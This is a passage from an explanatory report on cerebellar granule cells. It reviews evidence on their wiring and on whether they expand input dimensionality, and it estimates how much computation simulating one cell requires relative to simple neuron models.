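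The comparison may also exaggerate how much sharing to expect, because the random models appear to use only the 166 endings that the 53 cells contacted. In the real data, each of those endings has at least one contact by definition. Random assignment leaves some with none and puts more contacts on the others. If the cells had instead chosen at random from about 410 endings, ignoring distance, they would have touched about 166 of them, and those would have had an average of 1.28 contacts each, with a standard deviation of 0.55. The study reports an average of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 0.52, so the real wiring may be close to random.

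The same study identifies 11 cells that favoured endings containing VGluT1, a protein that loads transmitter into vesicles, and two that favoured endings without it. By chance alone, roughly five cells would meet the cut-off for each group. Eleven is more than expected, but the two that favoured endings without VGluT1 are not evidence of a separate type.

### What grouped wiring makes easier to learn

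Dorrell and Latham used mathematics to work out how non-random wiring would affect what the circuit learns. They treat it as kernel regression, a machine learning method in which inputs pass through fixed nonlinear units and only the output weights change. If x is the mossy fibre activity, J the set of connection strengths and φ the nonlinearity, the granule cell activity is φ(Jx). The kernel

k(x, x′) = φ(Jx) · φ(Jx′)

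measures how similar two inputs look in the granular layer. After the network learns the correct output for one input, its response to any other input is proportional to the kernel between them. It therefore learns quickly when inputs that look alike need similar outputs.

A task can be split into independent components, and the network learns each one to the extent

λ / (λ + κ).

Here λ is large if the component assigns similar outputs to similar inputs, and κ shrinks as the number of training examples grows. When κ is 1, the network learns 80% of a component whose λ is 4, but only 20% of one whose λ is 0.25. With enough examples to reduce κ to 0.1, it learns 98% of the first and 71% of the second. The wiring therefore matters most when the network has few training examples.

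Grouped wiring can be modelled by correlating the strengths of a cell's connections to two of its inputs, with correlation ρ. This has the same effect as multiplying the sum of the two signals by √(1 + ρ) and their difference by √(1 − ρ) before they reach a randomly wired network. With ρ at 0.5, the sum is multiplied by 1.7 times as much as the difference. The network then generalises well on tasks that depend on the group's total activity, but needs more examples to learn which member of the group was active. If cells connect more strongly to one particular input, tasks that depend on it become easier.

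The model has only three inputs, although similar effects appeared in a version with sparse connections and 10% of the cells active. The evidence for groups of inputs comes from the fruit fly, while the mouse data that Dorrell and Latham cite show mainly that some inputs have more connections than others. Their result is therefore a prediction about the mouse rather than an explanation of its wiring. It does suggest that grouping would be useful when the fibres in a group carry noisy copies of one signal, because the differences between them are then mostly noise and a circuit loses little by discarding them.

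### The effect on the cost of one cell

The rodent experiments show that at least some granule cells receive the varied inputs that recoding requires. Simulating a cell that recodes its inputs takes no more arithmetic than simulating one that filters noise, because both add four inputs and apply a threshold. This takes about ten operations if the four inputs are independent. If all four always carried the same signal, a simulation could replace them with one input and use about four operations. With an average of 3.2 different signals, it would use about eight.

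The dispute over inputs can therefore lower the estimated computation for one cell by a factor of about two and a half, but it is not a reason to raise the estimate. A computer that transmits signals without noise might not need the noise filters at all. A simulation could also need fewer cells if combinations of inputs repeat, since one simulated cell could replace several with the same inputs and the same response. It could not replace cells that share their inputs but respond with different timing.

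## Whether the granule cell population expands its input

If many granule cells repeat the same combinations of inputs, the population may carry little more than the mossy fibres do, however many cells there are. Marr and Albus's theory predicts that few granule cells are active at once, and implies that their joint activity has more dimensions than the mossy fibre activity that drives them. A circuit could meet only one of these conditions, because a population's activity can vary along many dimensions even when most of its cells are active.

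For decades nobody could check either prediction on many cells in an awake animal, because granule cells are so small and crowded that an electrode can usually record from only one at a time. Researchers can now make the cells produce a protein that glows when calcium enters, which happens when a cell fires, and watch hundreds of them at once through a microscope.

### Recordings of dense activity

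Some of the first results came from zebrafish larvae, which are nearly transparent. *Sensorimotor Representations in Cerebellar Granule Cells in Larval Zebrafish Are Dense* (Knogler, Markov and colleagues, 2017) analysed 12,283 granule cells from 16 fish. According to the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology's *Live from the cerebellum, the center for sensory-motor integration*, this was the first recording from all the granule cells of an awake, behaving vertebrate. In a mouse, a microscope can cover only a small fraction of these cells.

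The fish saw flashes lasting 50 milliseconds to 3 seconds and stripes moving at several speeds, and received a mild electric shock. On average, more than half of the granule cells brightened by over 150% at some point. That figure uses each cell's largest response to any stimulus, so it could be much higher than the fraction active at any one moment. *Signatures of motion processing and decisions in the larval zebrafish brain* (Štih, 2021), a thesis by one of the researchers, gives a more relevant result. The cells showed several types of response, and most cells of each type were active together.

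Larval fish may be a poor guide to adult mammals. Knogler and colleagues found between zero and four claws per cell in a sample of 107 larval granule cells, and a cell with one claw can only relay its input. Electrode recordings from a few cells also showed no variety in timing among cells that responded to the same flash, but the more recent *Comparing the Representation of a Simple Visual Stimulus across the Cerebellar Network* found some variety over several seconds.

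Sylvester, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*, recorded from zebrafish whose eyes were following a moving scene. Again, a significant fraction of the granule cells responded at any given time. But their responses were more varied than those in the main regions that send input to the cerebellum, so the granular layer seemed to add some diversity despite its dense activity.

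Mice gave similar results. *Cerebellar granule cells acquire a widespread predictive feedback signal during motor learning* (Giovannucci, Badura and colleagues, 2017) followed granule cells over several days as mice learned to blink before a puff of air. At first the cells responded to the warning stimulus and the puff. By the end, two thirds of the cells had acquired a response that matched or preceded the learned blink. The cells' activity also rose and fell together from trial to trial, which makes much of it redundant.

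Xie and colleagues list two studies by Mark Wagner's group, from 2017 and 2019, among those that found dense activity. In the first, mice moved a forelimb to earn sugar water after a delay. Some granule cells responded to the reward, some to its absence, and others while the mouse waited for it. The second study also used a forelimb task, and found that activity was highly correlated across granule cells and had few dimensions.

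### High-dimensional activity in the axons

In *Cerebellar granule cell axons support high-dimensional representations*, Lanore, Cayco-Gajic and colleagues (2021) recorded from 135 to 700 parallel fibres at a time in crus I of five mice. They let the mice rest, run on a wheel and move their whiskers freely, because granule cells have little to represent when a mouse repeats one movement.

Recording from axons avoids a problem with cell bodies, which might look active when a granule cell receives input without firing. The cell body is so close to the cell's synapses that calcium entering through them can mix with calcium from spikes. The swellings along a parallel fibre are far from those synapses and brighten strongly when the cell fires.

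About 66% of the fibres were more active when the mouse was moving, 19% were more active when it was resting and 15% showed no clear preference. More cells were active than the small set that Marr and Albus expected. But the direction with the most variation accounted for only 10% of the total variation, so the fibres were not simply rising and falling together.

In samples of 300 fibres, Lanore and colleagues identified an average of 21.6 dimensions, which explained 34% of the variation. They found more dimensions in recordings with less noise, and extending this trend to a recording without noise gave 62, or about one for every five fibres. The figure of 21.6 is safer because 62 is extrapolated well beyond the data. Still, the number of dimensions kept rising with sample size, at about one for every four or five fibres, in samples of up to 650.

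The extra dimensions carried useful information. Lanore and colleagues could predict whisker position much better from many dimensions than from the first ten, and the best predictions used about 225 fibres. Activity during rest and during movement also varied in nearly perpendicular directions, with an average angle of 80° between them, compared with 29° in shuffled data. The directions remained nearly perpendicular when the researchers removed the fibres whose activity differed most between the two states.

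These results show that granule cells can carry high-dimensional signals, but not that they create the extra dimensions, because the researchers did not record from the mossy fibres. Activity in the neocortex is also high-dimensional during spontaneous behaviour, so the granule cells could be receiving input that is already high-dimensional.

### How the method affects the answer

Crowding can make cells' activity look more alike than it is. PsyPost reports that the cells in the blinking experiment were packed so tightly that it was hard to tell which cell a signal came from. If two neighbouring cells are independent but 30% of each one's signal leaks into the other's recording, the recordings will have a correlation of 0.55 (0.6 / 1.09).

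The calcium indicator can make activity look denser or sparser than it is. A slow one exaggerates how many cells are active together, as Kawato and colleagues pointed out in defence of Marr and Albus. But GCaMP6f, which Lanore and colleagues used, responds weakly to single spikes, so a cell that fires only one or two may look silent. Software that finds cells by their changes in brightness inflates the measured fraction of active cells, because it misses cells whose brightness doesn't change.

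Recording from too few cells hides differences in dimensionality. If mossy fibre activity could reach 50 dimensions and the activity of the granule cells it feeds could reach 200, the formula for M equally variable cells gives about 25 and 40 dimensions for a sample of 50 cells from each population. The fourfold expansion would then appear to be only 1.6-fold. With 300 cells from each, the figures would be about 43 and 120.

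Researchers also define dimensionality differently. Lanore and colleagues counted the directions that helped to predict new data, while the usual formula gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. If activity varies in 62 independent directions, and the second has 1/2 the variance of the first, the third 1/3, and so on, a count gives 62 but the formula gives about 14. If the variances fall faster, in proportion to 1/n¹·⁵ for the nth direction, the count is still 62 but the formula gives only 4.6.

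Averaging over trials reduces the number further because it keeps only what happens at the same time in every trial, and removes things like an occasional whisker movement or a change in posture. This is sensible for studying a learned movement, but it would be a poor way to find out how much a population of granule cells can represent.

Differences in what the researchers measured therefore explain some of the conflict between the recordings. The same granule cells and wiring could produce very different results in a mouse pressing a lever and a mouse moving freely. The density of the activity is harder to attribute to what was measured, because it appears in both cell bodies and axons.

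### Why a motor task might favour dense activity

Sparse activity is useful when similar situations can need completely different responses. But reaching for a cup 10 centimetres away requires nearly the same commands as reaching for one 11 centimetres away, so a circuit that encoded the two reaches as unrelated would have to learn each separately.

Xie and colleagues tested networks on both kinds of task. When the network had to sort random patterns into two arbitrary categories, it made the fewest errors with less than 10% of the granule cells active, regardless of the number of patterns or the amount of noise. The best fraction of active cells was much higher when the correct output changed smoothly with the input, especially if the output changed slowly or the network had few examples to learn from.

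A simpler network shows the trade-off. Its two-dimensional input moves around a circle at a steady speed, as a signal tracking the phase of a repeated movement might. Each granule cell responds most strongly to one point on the circle and outputs the amount by which its input exceeds a threshold. The table gives the dimensionality of the granule cell activity and the similarity of the activity at two points on the circle (100% means identical).

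| Cells active at once | Dimensions of granule cell activity | Similarity of points 10° apart | Similarity of points 90° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 99% | 32% |
| 25% | 5.9 | 94% | 0% |
| 5% | 32 | 26% | 0% |

With 5% of the cells active, the population has 32 dimensions, but what a Purkinje cell learns at one point barely applies 10° away, so the cell would need training at dozens of points to learn a smooth movement. With 25% active, a few examples would cover the whole circle. High dimensionality therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, and Xie and colleagues argue that it cannot by itself explain how well a network learns.

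The cells in all three rows are simple units with the same kind of threshold. Dense, low-dimensional activity in an animal may therefore just reflect low thresholds and a smooth task. It doesn't show that the animal's granule cells lack thresholds or that they only relay their inputs.

This theory also fits the fruit fly, in which 5% to 10% of Kenyon cells respond to an odour. Recognising smells is more like sorting random patterns than moving a limb is. Researchers could test the theory in the cerebellum by comparing regions that do different jobs. Activity should be sparser where an animal learns arbitrary associations than where it makes smooth corrections to a movement. If dense activity were equally common everywhere, the theory would be much less convincing.

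### What the pons passes on

About half of the mossy fibre input to granule cells comes from the pons, where signals from across the cerebral cortex converge. It seems odd for these signals to pass through such a narrow relay if the purpose of the granule cell layer is to expand its input.

*Optimal information routing to cerebellum-like structures* (Muscinelli et al., 2022), a conference abstract, proposes that the relay selects the part of the cortical activity that matters for the task, and that the granule cells then expand only that part. Muscinelli, Wagner and Ashok Litwin-Kumar published a fuller version of the theory in 2023. It accounts for the strong correlations in Wagner's 2019 recordings, because a simple task has few relevant signals to expand.

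Suppose cortical activity has 50 dimensions, of which five matter for the task. The pons passes on those five, and the granule cells expand them to 20. Someone who compared the cortex with the granule cells would see a drop from 50 to 20 and wrongly conclude that there was no expansion. To detect the fourfold expansion, they would need to record from the mossy fibres, which carry the granule cells' input.

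The idea is plausible, and the fly's smell system has a similar bottleneck. But it makes the classical theory harder to test with existing recordings, because almost any result in granule cells is consistent with some form of selection in the pons.

### A code shared by large groups of cells

Gilbert and Rasmussen (2025), in *The cerebellum converts input data into a hyper low-resolution granule cell code*, reject expansion entirely. They propose that the granular layer is a network of linear units, each of which takes a random sample of the firing rates around it. In their model, the information is in the overall spread of rates across a large group of cells, and any random sample of the group contains the same information.

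The hypothesis starts from the anatomy of mossy fibres, whose endings form clusters averaging about 200 by 150 micrometres. Endings from about 180 fibres mix at random within an area of that size. Each fibre has several such clusters, lined up along a narrow strip of the cerebellum. Gilbert and Rasmussen suggest that the cerebellum does not distinguish between signals within one strip. They accept that this discards an enormous amount of detail, but think it protects the signal from noise in individual cells.

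They also cite many recordings in which cerebellar neurons pass on firing rates almost linearly. If granule cells were strictly linear, they could not add dimensions to their input, as Sanger and colleagues' simulation showed. But in Gilbert and Rasmussen's simulation, the circuit also regulates how many granule cells fire. A cell that is silent below some level of input and linear above it is a threshold unit. If different inputs switched on different cells, the population would have more dimensions than its input.

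The many dimensions that Lanore and colleagues found are weaker evidence against a low-resolution code than they appear, because parallel fibres are long. A fibre about 6 millimetres long would cross 40 strips, each 150 micrometres wide, so the fibres passing one point could come from dozens of strips, each with its own message. A better test would be to record from many granule cell bodies within one strip while an animal behaved freely. If small groups of those cells carried reliably different information, the hypothesis would be wrong.

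### Two skills in the same mice

*Granule cells reorient cortical trajectories to separate contexts* (Garcia-Garcia, Wójcik and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026) provides the most detailed evidence against the classical kind of expansion. The researchers recorded from the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum of mice at the same time, following the same cells through two different tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *Granule cells reorient cortical manifolds to separate contexts but preserve their geometry*, gives the full measurements.

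The Transmitter's *Cerebellum discerns similar actions by reorienting activity* (2026) illustrates the problem with the example of learning to grasp a tennis ball and a strawberry. The movements are alike, so reusing what one has learned would be efficient, but using the same grip for both would ruin the strawberry.

In one task, nine mice used a paw to push a handle. In the other, they ran on a ball through a virtual corridor. Both tasks ended with a one-second wait for a drop of water, and the mice learned to start licking just before it arrived. The researchers recorded from neurons whose axons lead to the pons from the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. They also recorded from granule cells in crus I, crus II and a neighbouring lobule. A typical session covered 143 cortical neurons and 175 granule cells.

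Within each task, granule cell activity had about as many dimensions as cortical activity. During reaching, the average was 5.0 for granule cells and 4.2 for cortical cells. During running, it was 3.9 for granule cells and 4.3 for cortical cells. The order of events also looked similar in the two regions, and the granule cells preserved most of the shape of the cortical activity (rank correlation 0.82). These numbers hardly changed as the researchers added more cells to the sample.

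When the mice switched tasks, granule cell activity changed more than cortical activity. The correlation between a neuron's activity during reaching and its activity during running was 0.58 for cortical neurons and 0.23 for granule cells. For the main patterns shared across each population, the correlation was 0.83 in the cortex and 0.24 in the granule cells. The regions did not differ in this way when the mice repeated the same task on different days, so the granule cells were not simply less stable.

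The change was coordinated across cells. The two largest components of the activity, plotted against each other, trace a loop over a trial. The cortical loops for the two tasks nearly overlapped. The granule cell loops had similar shapes, but one was rotated relative to the other. In one mouse the rotation was about 19° in the cortex and 73° in the granule cells. Some loops had also tilted into other dimensions.

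A decoder trained on cortical activity to distinguish waiting from receiving water in one task was 90% accurate in the other task. A decoder trained on granule cell activity was 68% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. A Purkinje cell could therefore respond differently in the two tasks more easily with input from granule cells than with input from the cortex.

The separation was greatest in mice that had learned both tasks well, which suggests that it is useful but does not prove it. In a separate experiment on four mice, silencing granule cells with light eliminated the early licking in both tasks, so the behaviour depends on granule cells. To show that it depends on the rotation, researchers would have to disrupt the rotation and leave the rest of the activity intact.

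#### How much this counts against expansion

The University of Oxford (2026), where part of the team worked, says the findings challenge the idea that granule cells mainly separate information by making it high-dimensional. They do challenge the sparse version of that idea. But a dense version of the classical circuit could produce a similar number of dimensions, since the circle calculation gives 2.7 to 5.9 for threshold units when between a quarter and half of them are active.

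The indicators are unlikely to explain the low dimensionality of the granule cells. The glow of the faster indicator, used in granule cells, fades in about 140 milliseconds, compared with 530 for the slower one used in cortical cells. Over the four-second analysis window, even random activity would reach only about 6 to 8 dimensions with the slower indicator, but at least 17 with the faster one. The true dimensionality of the cortical activity could therefore be higher than the measured 4.2, which would make it less likely that granule cells expand the cortical signal.

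However, the study compared granule cells with the cortex, so the pons could have selected a few signals before they reached the granule cells. The researchers also averaged the activity over trials and kept only the cells that responded reliably in both tasks. Running on a ball involves balance, whisker movements and much visual input, and Garcia-Garcia and colleagues argue that the granule cells discarded most of this information. Averaging would have removed much of it from the analysis even if the granule cells had represented it in full.

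They suggest that granule cells are so numerous because the brain has to separate hundreds of contexts. Each context might take only four or five dimensions, but all of them together might take many more. This is a kind of expansion, though it differs from the one Marr described. The experiment had only two contexts, so it couldn't show how much the total would grow with more contexts.

The tilting that the researchers observed is probably more important for storing many skills than the rotation in their title. Suppose a Purkinje cell reads only the two main components of the loop and learns a weight for each. Those weights determine its output in the first task. If the loop only rotates within its plane, the same weights and the angle of rotation determine its output in the second. The two outputs differ, but the cell cannot learn them independently unless the activity also moves into new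 directions. Learning hundreds of unrelated outputs would take many such directions.

#### The simulated circuit

Garcia-Garcia and colleagues tested whether rotation helps learning by simulating 100 mossy fibres and 10,000 granule cells, with four random inputs to each granule cell. The network alternated between two tasks that required it to predict the next part of a loop. One version relayed the input with dense activity, another used a high threshold that left about 1% of the cells active, and a third rotated the input differently for each task.

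The sparse network learned slowly because it represented neighbouring points on the loop as unrelated. The relay learned quickly, but learning one task damaged its performance on the other. The network with rotation learned quickly and forgot much less. This demonstrates the trade-off well, but having only 1% of cells active is extreme for a smooth task. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that a network with perhaps 20% or 30% of its cells active would have done better.

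The simulation also does not explain where the rotation comes from. The researchers applied it to the input before it reached the granule cells, and gave the network a signal identifying the task. The granule cells in all three versions were simple units that added four inputs and applied a threshold. If the brain works like the simulation, the rotation happens before the granule cells or comes from a signal about context, and each granule cell is no more complicated than Marr thought.

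Garcia-Garcia and colleagues propose that context changes the gain of a granule cell's inputs. If one input follows the sine of the loop's phase and another the cosine, changing their relative strength shifts when the cell is most active. But changing the two strengths in the same way for every cell would stretch the loop instead of rotating it. A rotation requires different changes in different cells, and since mossy fibres only excite, some cells would also need inputs with the opposite phase. Inhibition confined to one dendrite could not select among inputs very well in such a compact cell. Mossy fibres that carry information about context, or a rotation that has already occurred in the pons, would be simpler explanations.

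### Comparing the input with the output

A 2026 conference poster from University College London, *Cerebellar expansion recoding during a mouse forelimb reaching task*, describes the kind of experiment that the earlier studies lacked. The team recorded from mossy fibres and parallel fibres simultaneously while mice reached for water at one location or at any of three. They used a newer indicator, GCaMP8m, and a microscope that corrects for brain movement.

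In the preliminary results, the parallel fibres were less active and less correlated than the mossy fibres. Both differences are in the direction Marr and Albus predicted. The researchers could decode the location the mouse was reaching for from either set of fibres, so the mossy fibres already carried that information. They were still comparing the dimensionality of the two populations, which is the more important test.

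Lower activity in the parallel fibres than in the mossy fibres is consistent with the dense activity in other studies, since half of the granule cells could be active while an even larger share of the mossy fibres is active. But part of the difference might come from the indicator. Mossy fibres often fire in fast bursts, which are easy to detect. If granule cells respond with only a few spikes, the indicator could miss some of those spikes and make parallel fibre activity appear sparser than it is.

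Settling the question would require recording individual spikes from both populations, perhaps with indicators that respond to voltage instead of calcium. Researchers would have to follow the same cells throughout as the animals did many different things, including several learned tasks. They should compare equal numbers of mossy fibres and granule cells, use the same definition of dimensionality for both, and include cells that stay silent. They should also record from mossy fibres that supply the granule cells in the sample.

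The competing theories would then predict different results. On the classical view, granule cells should have more dimensions than mossy fibres even within one task, and the gap should widen as the sample grows. If granule cells are linear, they should never have more dimensions than the full set of mossy fibres that supplies them. If they mainly separate contexts, the two populations should have similar numbers of dimensions within each task, but granule cells should have increasingly more than mossy fibres across tasks as the animal learns more of them. If mossy fibre activity already rotates between tasks, then granule cells do not compute the rotation that Garcia-Garcia and colleagues found.

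## What multiplier the evidence supports

The competing accounts of what granule cells do as a population all work with simple cells, so only evidence about single neurons could support a large multiplier. Most of that evidence concerns pyramidal cells, the large excitatory neurons of the cerebral cortex.

### Copying a neuron with an artificial network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to predict its spikes. They fed random input to a detailed computer model of a rat pyramidal cell for more than 200 hours of simulated time. They then trained networks of many sizes to predict whether the modeled cell would fire in each millisecond.

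A network with seven layers of 128 units predicted the spikes well when given the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Other networks with five to eight layers also met the researchers' standard. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. A single hidden unit was enough for a leaky point neuron with 100 inputs.

That single unit does slightly more than the simple unit, because its output depends on the last 80 milliseconds of each input. For a cell with four inputs, it has 320 weights and needs about 640 operations every millisecond. But its learned weights faded exponentially with the age of the input, just as a cell's voltage decays. A running total that shrinks by a fixed fraction each millisecond gives the same result in about ten operations. The size of the network is therefore a guide to how complicated a cell's behaviour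 is, but it can greatly overstate the arithmetic needed to reproduce it.

Because a granule cell is electrically so compact, the result for the point neuron suggests a multiplier near 1, though this is an inference because the study did not include a granule cell. The researchers proposed using network size to compare cortical and hippocampal pyramidal cells with Purkinje cells. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) mentions the granule cell layer mainly as an extreme case of a circuit that spreads its input over many cells, which concerns the number of cells rather than the properties of each one.

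One obvious weakness of this inference is that granule cells also have NMDA receptors, which made the pyramidal cell so hard to copy. But the receptors had this effect by interacting with a large dendritic tree, whose branches can each amplify their own inputs. When the researchers confined the synapses to smaller parts of the tree, smaller networks could copy the cell.

In their experiment that came closest to a granule cell, a network with four hidden units copied a single branch of another pyramidal cell, with nine synapses that had NMDA receptors. One unit responded to recent input near the cell body and another to recent input far from it. The third responded most to input that moved along the branch towards the cell body, and the fourth combined prolonged distant input with precisely timed nearby input. All four responses depended on where the synapses were. A granule cell's four mossy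 fibre contacts are all about the same distance from its body, so a network copying it would probably need fewer than four units.

Researchers could test this directly by training networks of increasing size to predict the spikes of a detailed granule cell model, such as the one with 52 compartments, as it receives realistic mossy fibre bursts. If one or two units predicted the spikes well, the inference would be right. If it took dozens, the multiplier for granule cells should be much higher.

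### The cost of the seven-layer network

Carlsmith estimates that the seven-layer network, as described in an earlier version of the study, requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The model cell has 1,278 inputs, and each of the 128 units in the first layer receives 35 time steps of all of them. That layer requires 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiplications every millisecond, and the other six layers require 3.4 million. Each multiplication is paired with an addition, doubling the number of operations.

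Reducing the inputs from 1,278 to four would cut the first layer to about 18,000 multiplications but leave the other layers unchanged, so the total would fall by only about 60%. A granule cell estimate based on this network would then consist almost entirely of multiplications in layers that reproduce the dendritic tree of a cortical neuron.

The figure may be too high even for a pyramidal cell. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, because a smaller one that they did not find might work equally well. Carlsmith adds that something isn't necessarily as powerful as the system needed to predict it. For example, a hurricane takes a supercomputer to predict but can't perform the other tasks a supercomputer can.

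Better evidence would come from teaching a neuron to do a task that normally takes a large network. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) introduces a way to attempt this in simulation, using a network that imitates a detailed model of a pyramidal cell to work out how to adjust the strengths and positions of the cell's synapses. A pyramidal cell has thousands of synapses to adjust, while a granule cell has four, and moving one of those to another dendrite would make almost no electrical difference.

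### What a small cell can compute

In *Bounds on the computational complexity of neurons due to dendritic morphology*, Agrawal and Buice (2025) studied how a neuron's shape affects the functions it can learn. They tested model neurons with various dendritic trees on random rules that assigned a yes or no to each combination of on-off inputs. A neuron could learn most of these rules below a critical number of inputs, but few above it. The total size of the dendritic tree predicted this number best.

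By that measure, a granule cell should be close to the bottom of the scale. Its four dendrites total about 80 micrometres in length, compared with more than 6 centimetres for a human Purkinje cell. Agrawal and Buice place neurons in general between a threshold unit and a large deep network, which still allows big differences between cell types.

A cell with four on-off inputs has 16 possible input combinations, which allow 2¹⁶, or 65,536, rules for when to fire. Mossy fibres only excite, so if we assume that activating another one never stops the cell from firing, 168 rules remain. A weighted sum with a threshold can carry out 150 of them.

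The other 18 rules all depend on how the inputs are paired, such as firing when A and B are active together or when C and D are. A granule cell's separate dendrites could not implement these rules. So if the cell responds only to which inputs are active at one moment, it can hardly be more complicated than a simple unit.

### A ceiling from the shape of the dendrites

Inputs that vary in strength allow more computation in the dendrites, but the amount is still limited. Carlsmith credits the argument for this limit to Dario Amodei, who was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Many kinds of dendritic processing amount to adding up some of a cell's inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. Because dendrites branch like a tree, the number of these nonlinear steps cannot exceed the number of inputs.

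Carlsmith allows one operation for each addition and ten for each nonlinear step. A point neuron with n inputs then takes n + 10 operations per update. If each input also has its own nonlinear step before the cell body adds up the results, the total is

11n + n + 10 = 12n + 10.

A cell with four inputs takes 14 operations as a point neuron and 58 with a nonlinear step on every dendrite, so the multiplier is at most about 4. With 1,000 inputs, the totals are 1,010 and 12,010, and the maximum is about 12. The maximum is lower for a small cell because the final nonlinear step already accounts for most of the point neuron's operations. If the nonlinear function were as simple as setting negative values to zero, and each step took one operation, the totals for a granule cell would be 5 and 13, and the maximum would fall to about 2.6.

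The argument assumes that signals travel only towards the cell body. *On functions computed on trees* (2019), a mathematical study of this kind of processing, acknowledges that real spikes also travel back into the dendrites. One neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted was sceptical of the argument for large neurons. Both concerns matter less for a granule cell, because a returning spike reaches all four dendrites almost at once, so one extra variable could represent it.

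A granule cell's multiplier is probably below the upper limit of four, because its dendrites share nearly the same voltage. The limit is useful mainly because it would hold even if future experiments found some separate processing in each dendrite.

### The cost of memory

The tree argument puts an upper limit on how much a cell can do with its inputs at one moment, but it leaves out the computation needed to keep track of the cell's past.

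Gosui and Yamazaki (2016), in *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model*, provide a good starting point for estimating this cost. Their granule cell is a point neuron whose voltage u changes according to

C du/dt = −g₀(u − E₀) − (gₐ + gₙ)(u − Eₑ) − gᵢ(u − Eᵢ) − gₕ(u − Eₕ).

Each g is a conductance, and each E is the voltage towards which that conductance pulls the cell. The terms cover the leak (g₀), fast and slow excitation (gₐ and gₙ), inhibition (gᵢ) and a brief current after each spike that makes the cell less likely to fire again (gₕ). All the conductances except the leak jump when a spike occurs and then fade exponentially. Fast excitation fades with a time constant of 1.2 milliseconds, and slow excitation with one of 52 milliseconds. Inhibition has a fast part and a slow part.

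This makes six state variables, including the voltage. One update with the simplest numerical method takes about 17 operations: five to reduce the conductances, 11 to combine them and change the voltage, and one to check the threshold. Gosui and Yamazaki used a method that calculates the change in voltage twice per step, for a total of about 30 operations per step. Four synapses can share one variable for slow excitation because their effects fade at the same rate and add up.

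The mechanisms that seem hardest to leave out would add about as much again. With an update every millisecond:

- The effect of voltage on NMDA receptors takes one nonlinear step, or ten operations.
- Separate slow excitation at each synapse takes three more variables, or about six operations.
- Short-term depression needs an update only when a spike arrives. At 50 spikes a second on each of four fibres and 15 operations per spike, this averages three operations per millisecond.

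The total is 36 operations, or 2.6 times as many as the 14 for a four-input unit updated equally often.

Including all 13 fast variables from the mechanisms found in slices takes about 50 operations per update, at four operations each. If four of the variables also need a nonlinear function, the total is about 90, or six to seven times as many as the simple unit needs. Tracking calcium separately in each dendrite, which a model might need for learning, would add about 16 operations.

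These counts are rough, but they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more to justify a multiplier in the hundreds. They also err on the high side, because a model could update the slower variables, which change over a second, much less often than every millisecond.

### Three baselines

A multiplier is meaningful only relative to a specified baseline. The comparison above uses a unit with the same four inputs and update rate as the granule cell. A baseline of an average neuron with thousands of inputs will give a much lower multiplier for the same cell, and a spiking model will give another value.

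Carlsmith lists how many operations several standard neuron models require. The lowest figure is one operation every 10 milliseconds, for a model that applies a simple nonlinear function. Eugene Izhikevich's spiking model, which has two variables like the model Marín and colleagues fitted to granule cells, takes 13 operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents ion channels in more detail, takes 1,200 per millisecond.

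The table compares four models of a granule cell with three baselines. The unit with 3,000 inputs has close to the average number per neuron for the whole brain. Both simple units update every 10 milliseconds, and the spiking baseline is Izhikevich's model.

| Model of a granule cell | Cost (FLOP/s) | Relative to a four-input unit | Relative to a unit with 3,000 inputs | Relative to a spiking model |
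|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, every 10 milliseconds | 1,400 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Izhikevich's model, every millisecond | 13,000 | 9 | 0.04 | 1 |
| With slow excitation and depression, every millisecond | 36,000 | 26 | 0.1 | 3 |
| With all 13 fast variables, every millisecond | 50,000 to 90,000 | 36 to 64 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 4 to 7 |

The high numbers in the third column come mostly from the update rate. A simple unit updated every millisecond would need 14,000 FLOP/s, slightly more than Izhikevich's model. Most of the apparent complexity of a spiking neuron with four inputs is therefore the computation needed for precise timing. An estimate should not combine a fast update rate with a multiplier that already includes this computation, because that would count it twice.

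The evidence best supports counting a granule cell as 1 to 3 times a four-input unit that is updated equally often. A multiplier of 1 is suitable if the task needs only the recoding that Marr and Albus described, and 3 allows for the cell's different responses to bursts and scattered spikes. A multiplier of 7 would cover every fast mechanism in the earlier list, whether or not granule cells use it in a living animal.

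The 3,000-input baseline gives granule cells the same low weight as counting synapses does. This weight is compatible with a multiplier of 1 on the four-input baseline.

### What cerebellar simulations use

Most large simulations of the cerebellum use one of the less computationally demanding models for granule cells. According to Carlsmith, the futurist Ray Kurzweil reported that an early example, a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons, needed about 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10⁴ per neuron. This is close to what Izhikevich's model needs, although it is an average over all the simulated cells. Kurzweil multiplied the per-neuron figure by 10¹¹ neurons to get 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain.

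Gosui and Yamazaki simulated a cubic millimetre of a cat's cerebellum with about a million granule cells. Their program updated each cell every millisecond and ran in real time on four graphics processors. It reproduced how an eye movement reflex adapts over five days, with one hour of training and 23 hours of rest each day. Although nearly every neuron in the simulation was a granule cell, the slowest part of the calculation was adding up the signals that Golgi, basket and Purkinje cells receive from parallel fibres, rather than solving the granule cells' own equations.

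*Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) describes a model with 68 billion spiking neurons, about 99% of them granule cells. It was scaled up from an earlier cat-scale model with 1 billion neurons. Each neuron was a leaky integrate-and-fire unit that the program updated every 0.1 milliseconds. The simulation used all 82,944 nodes of the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer, and ran 578 times slower than real time.

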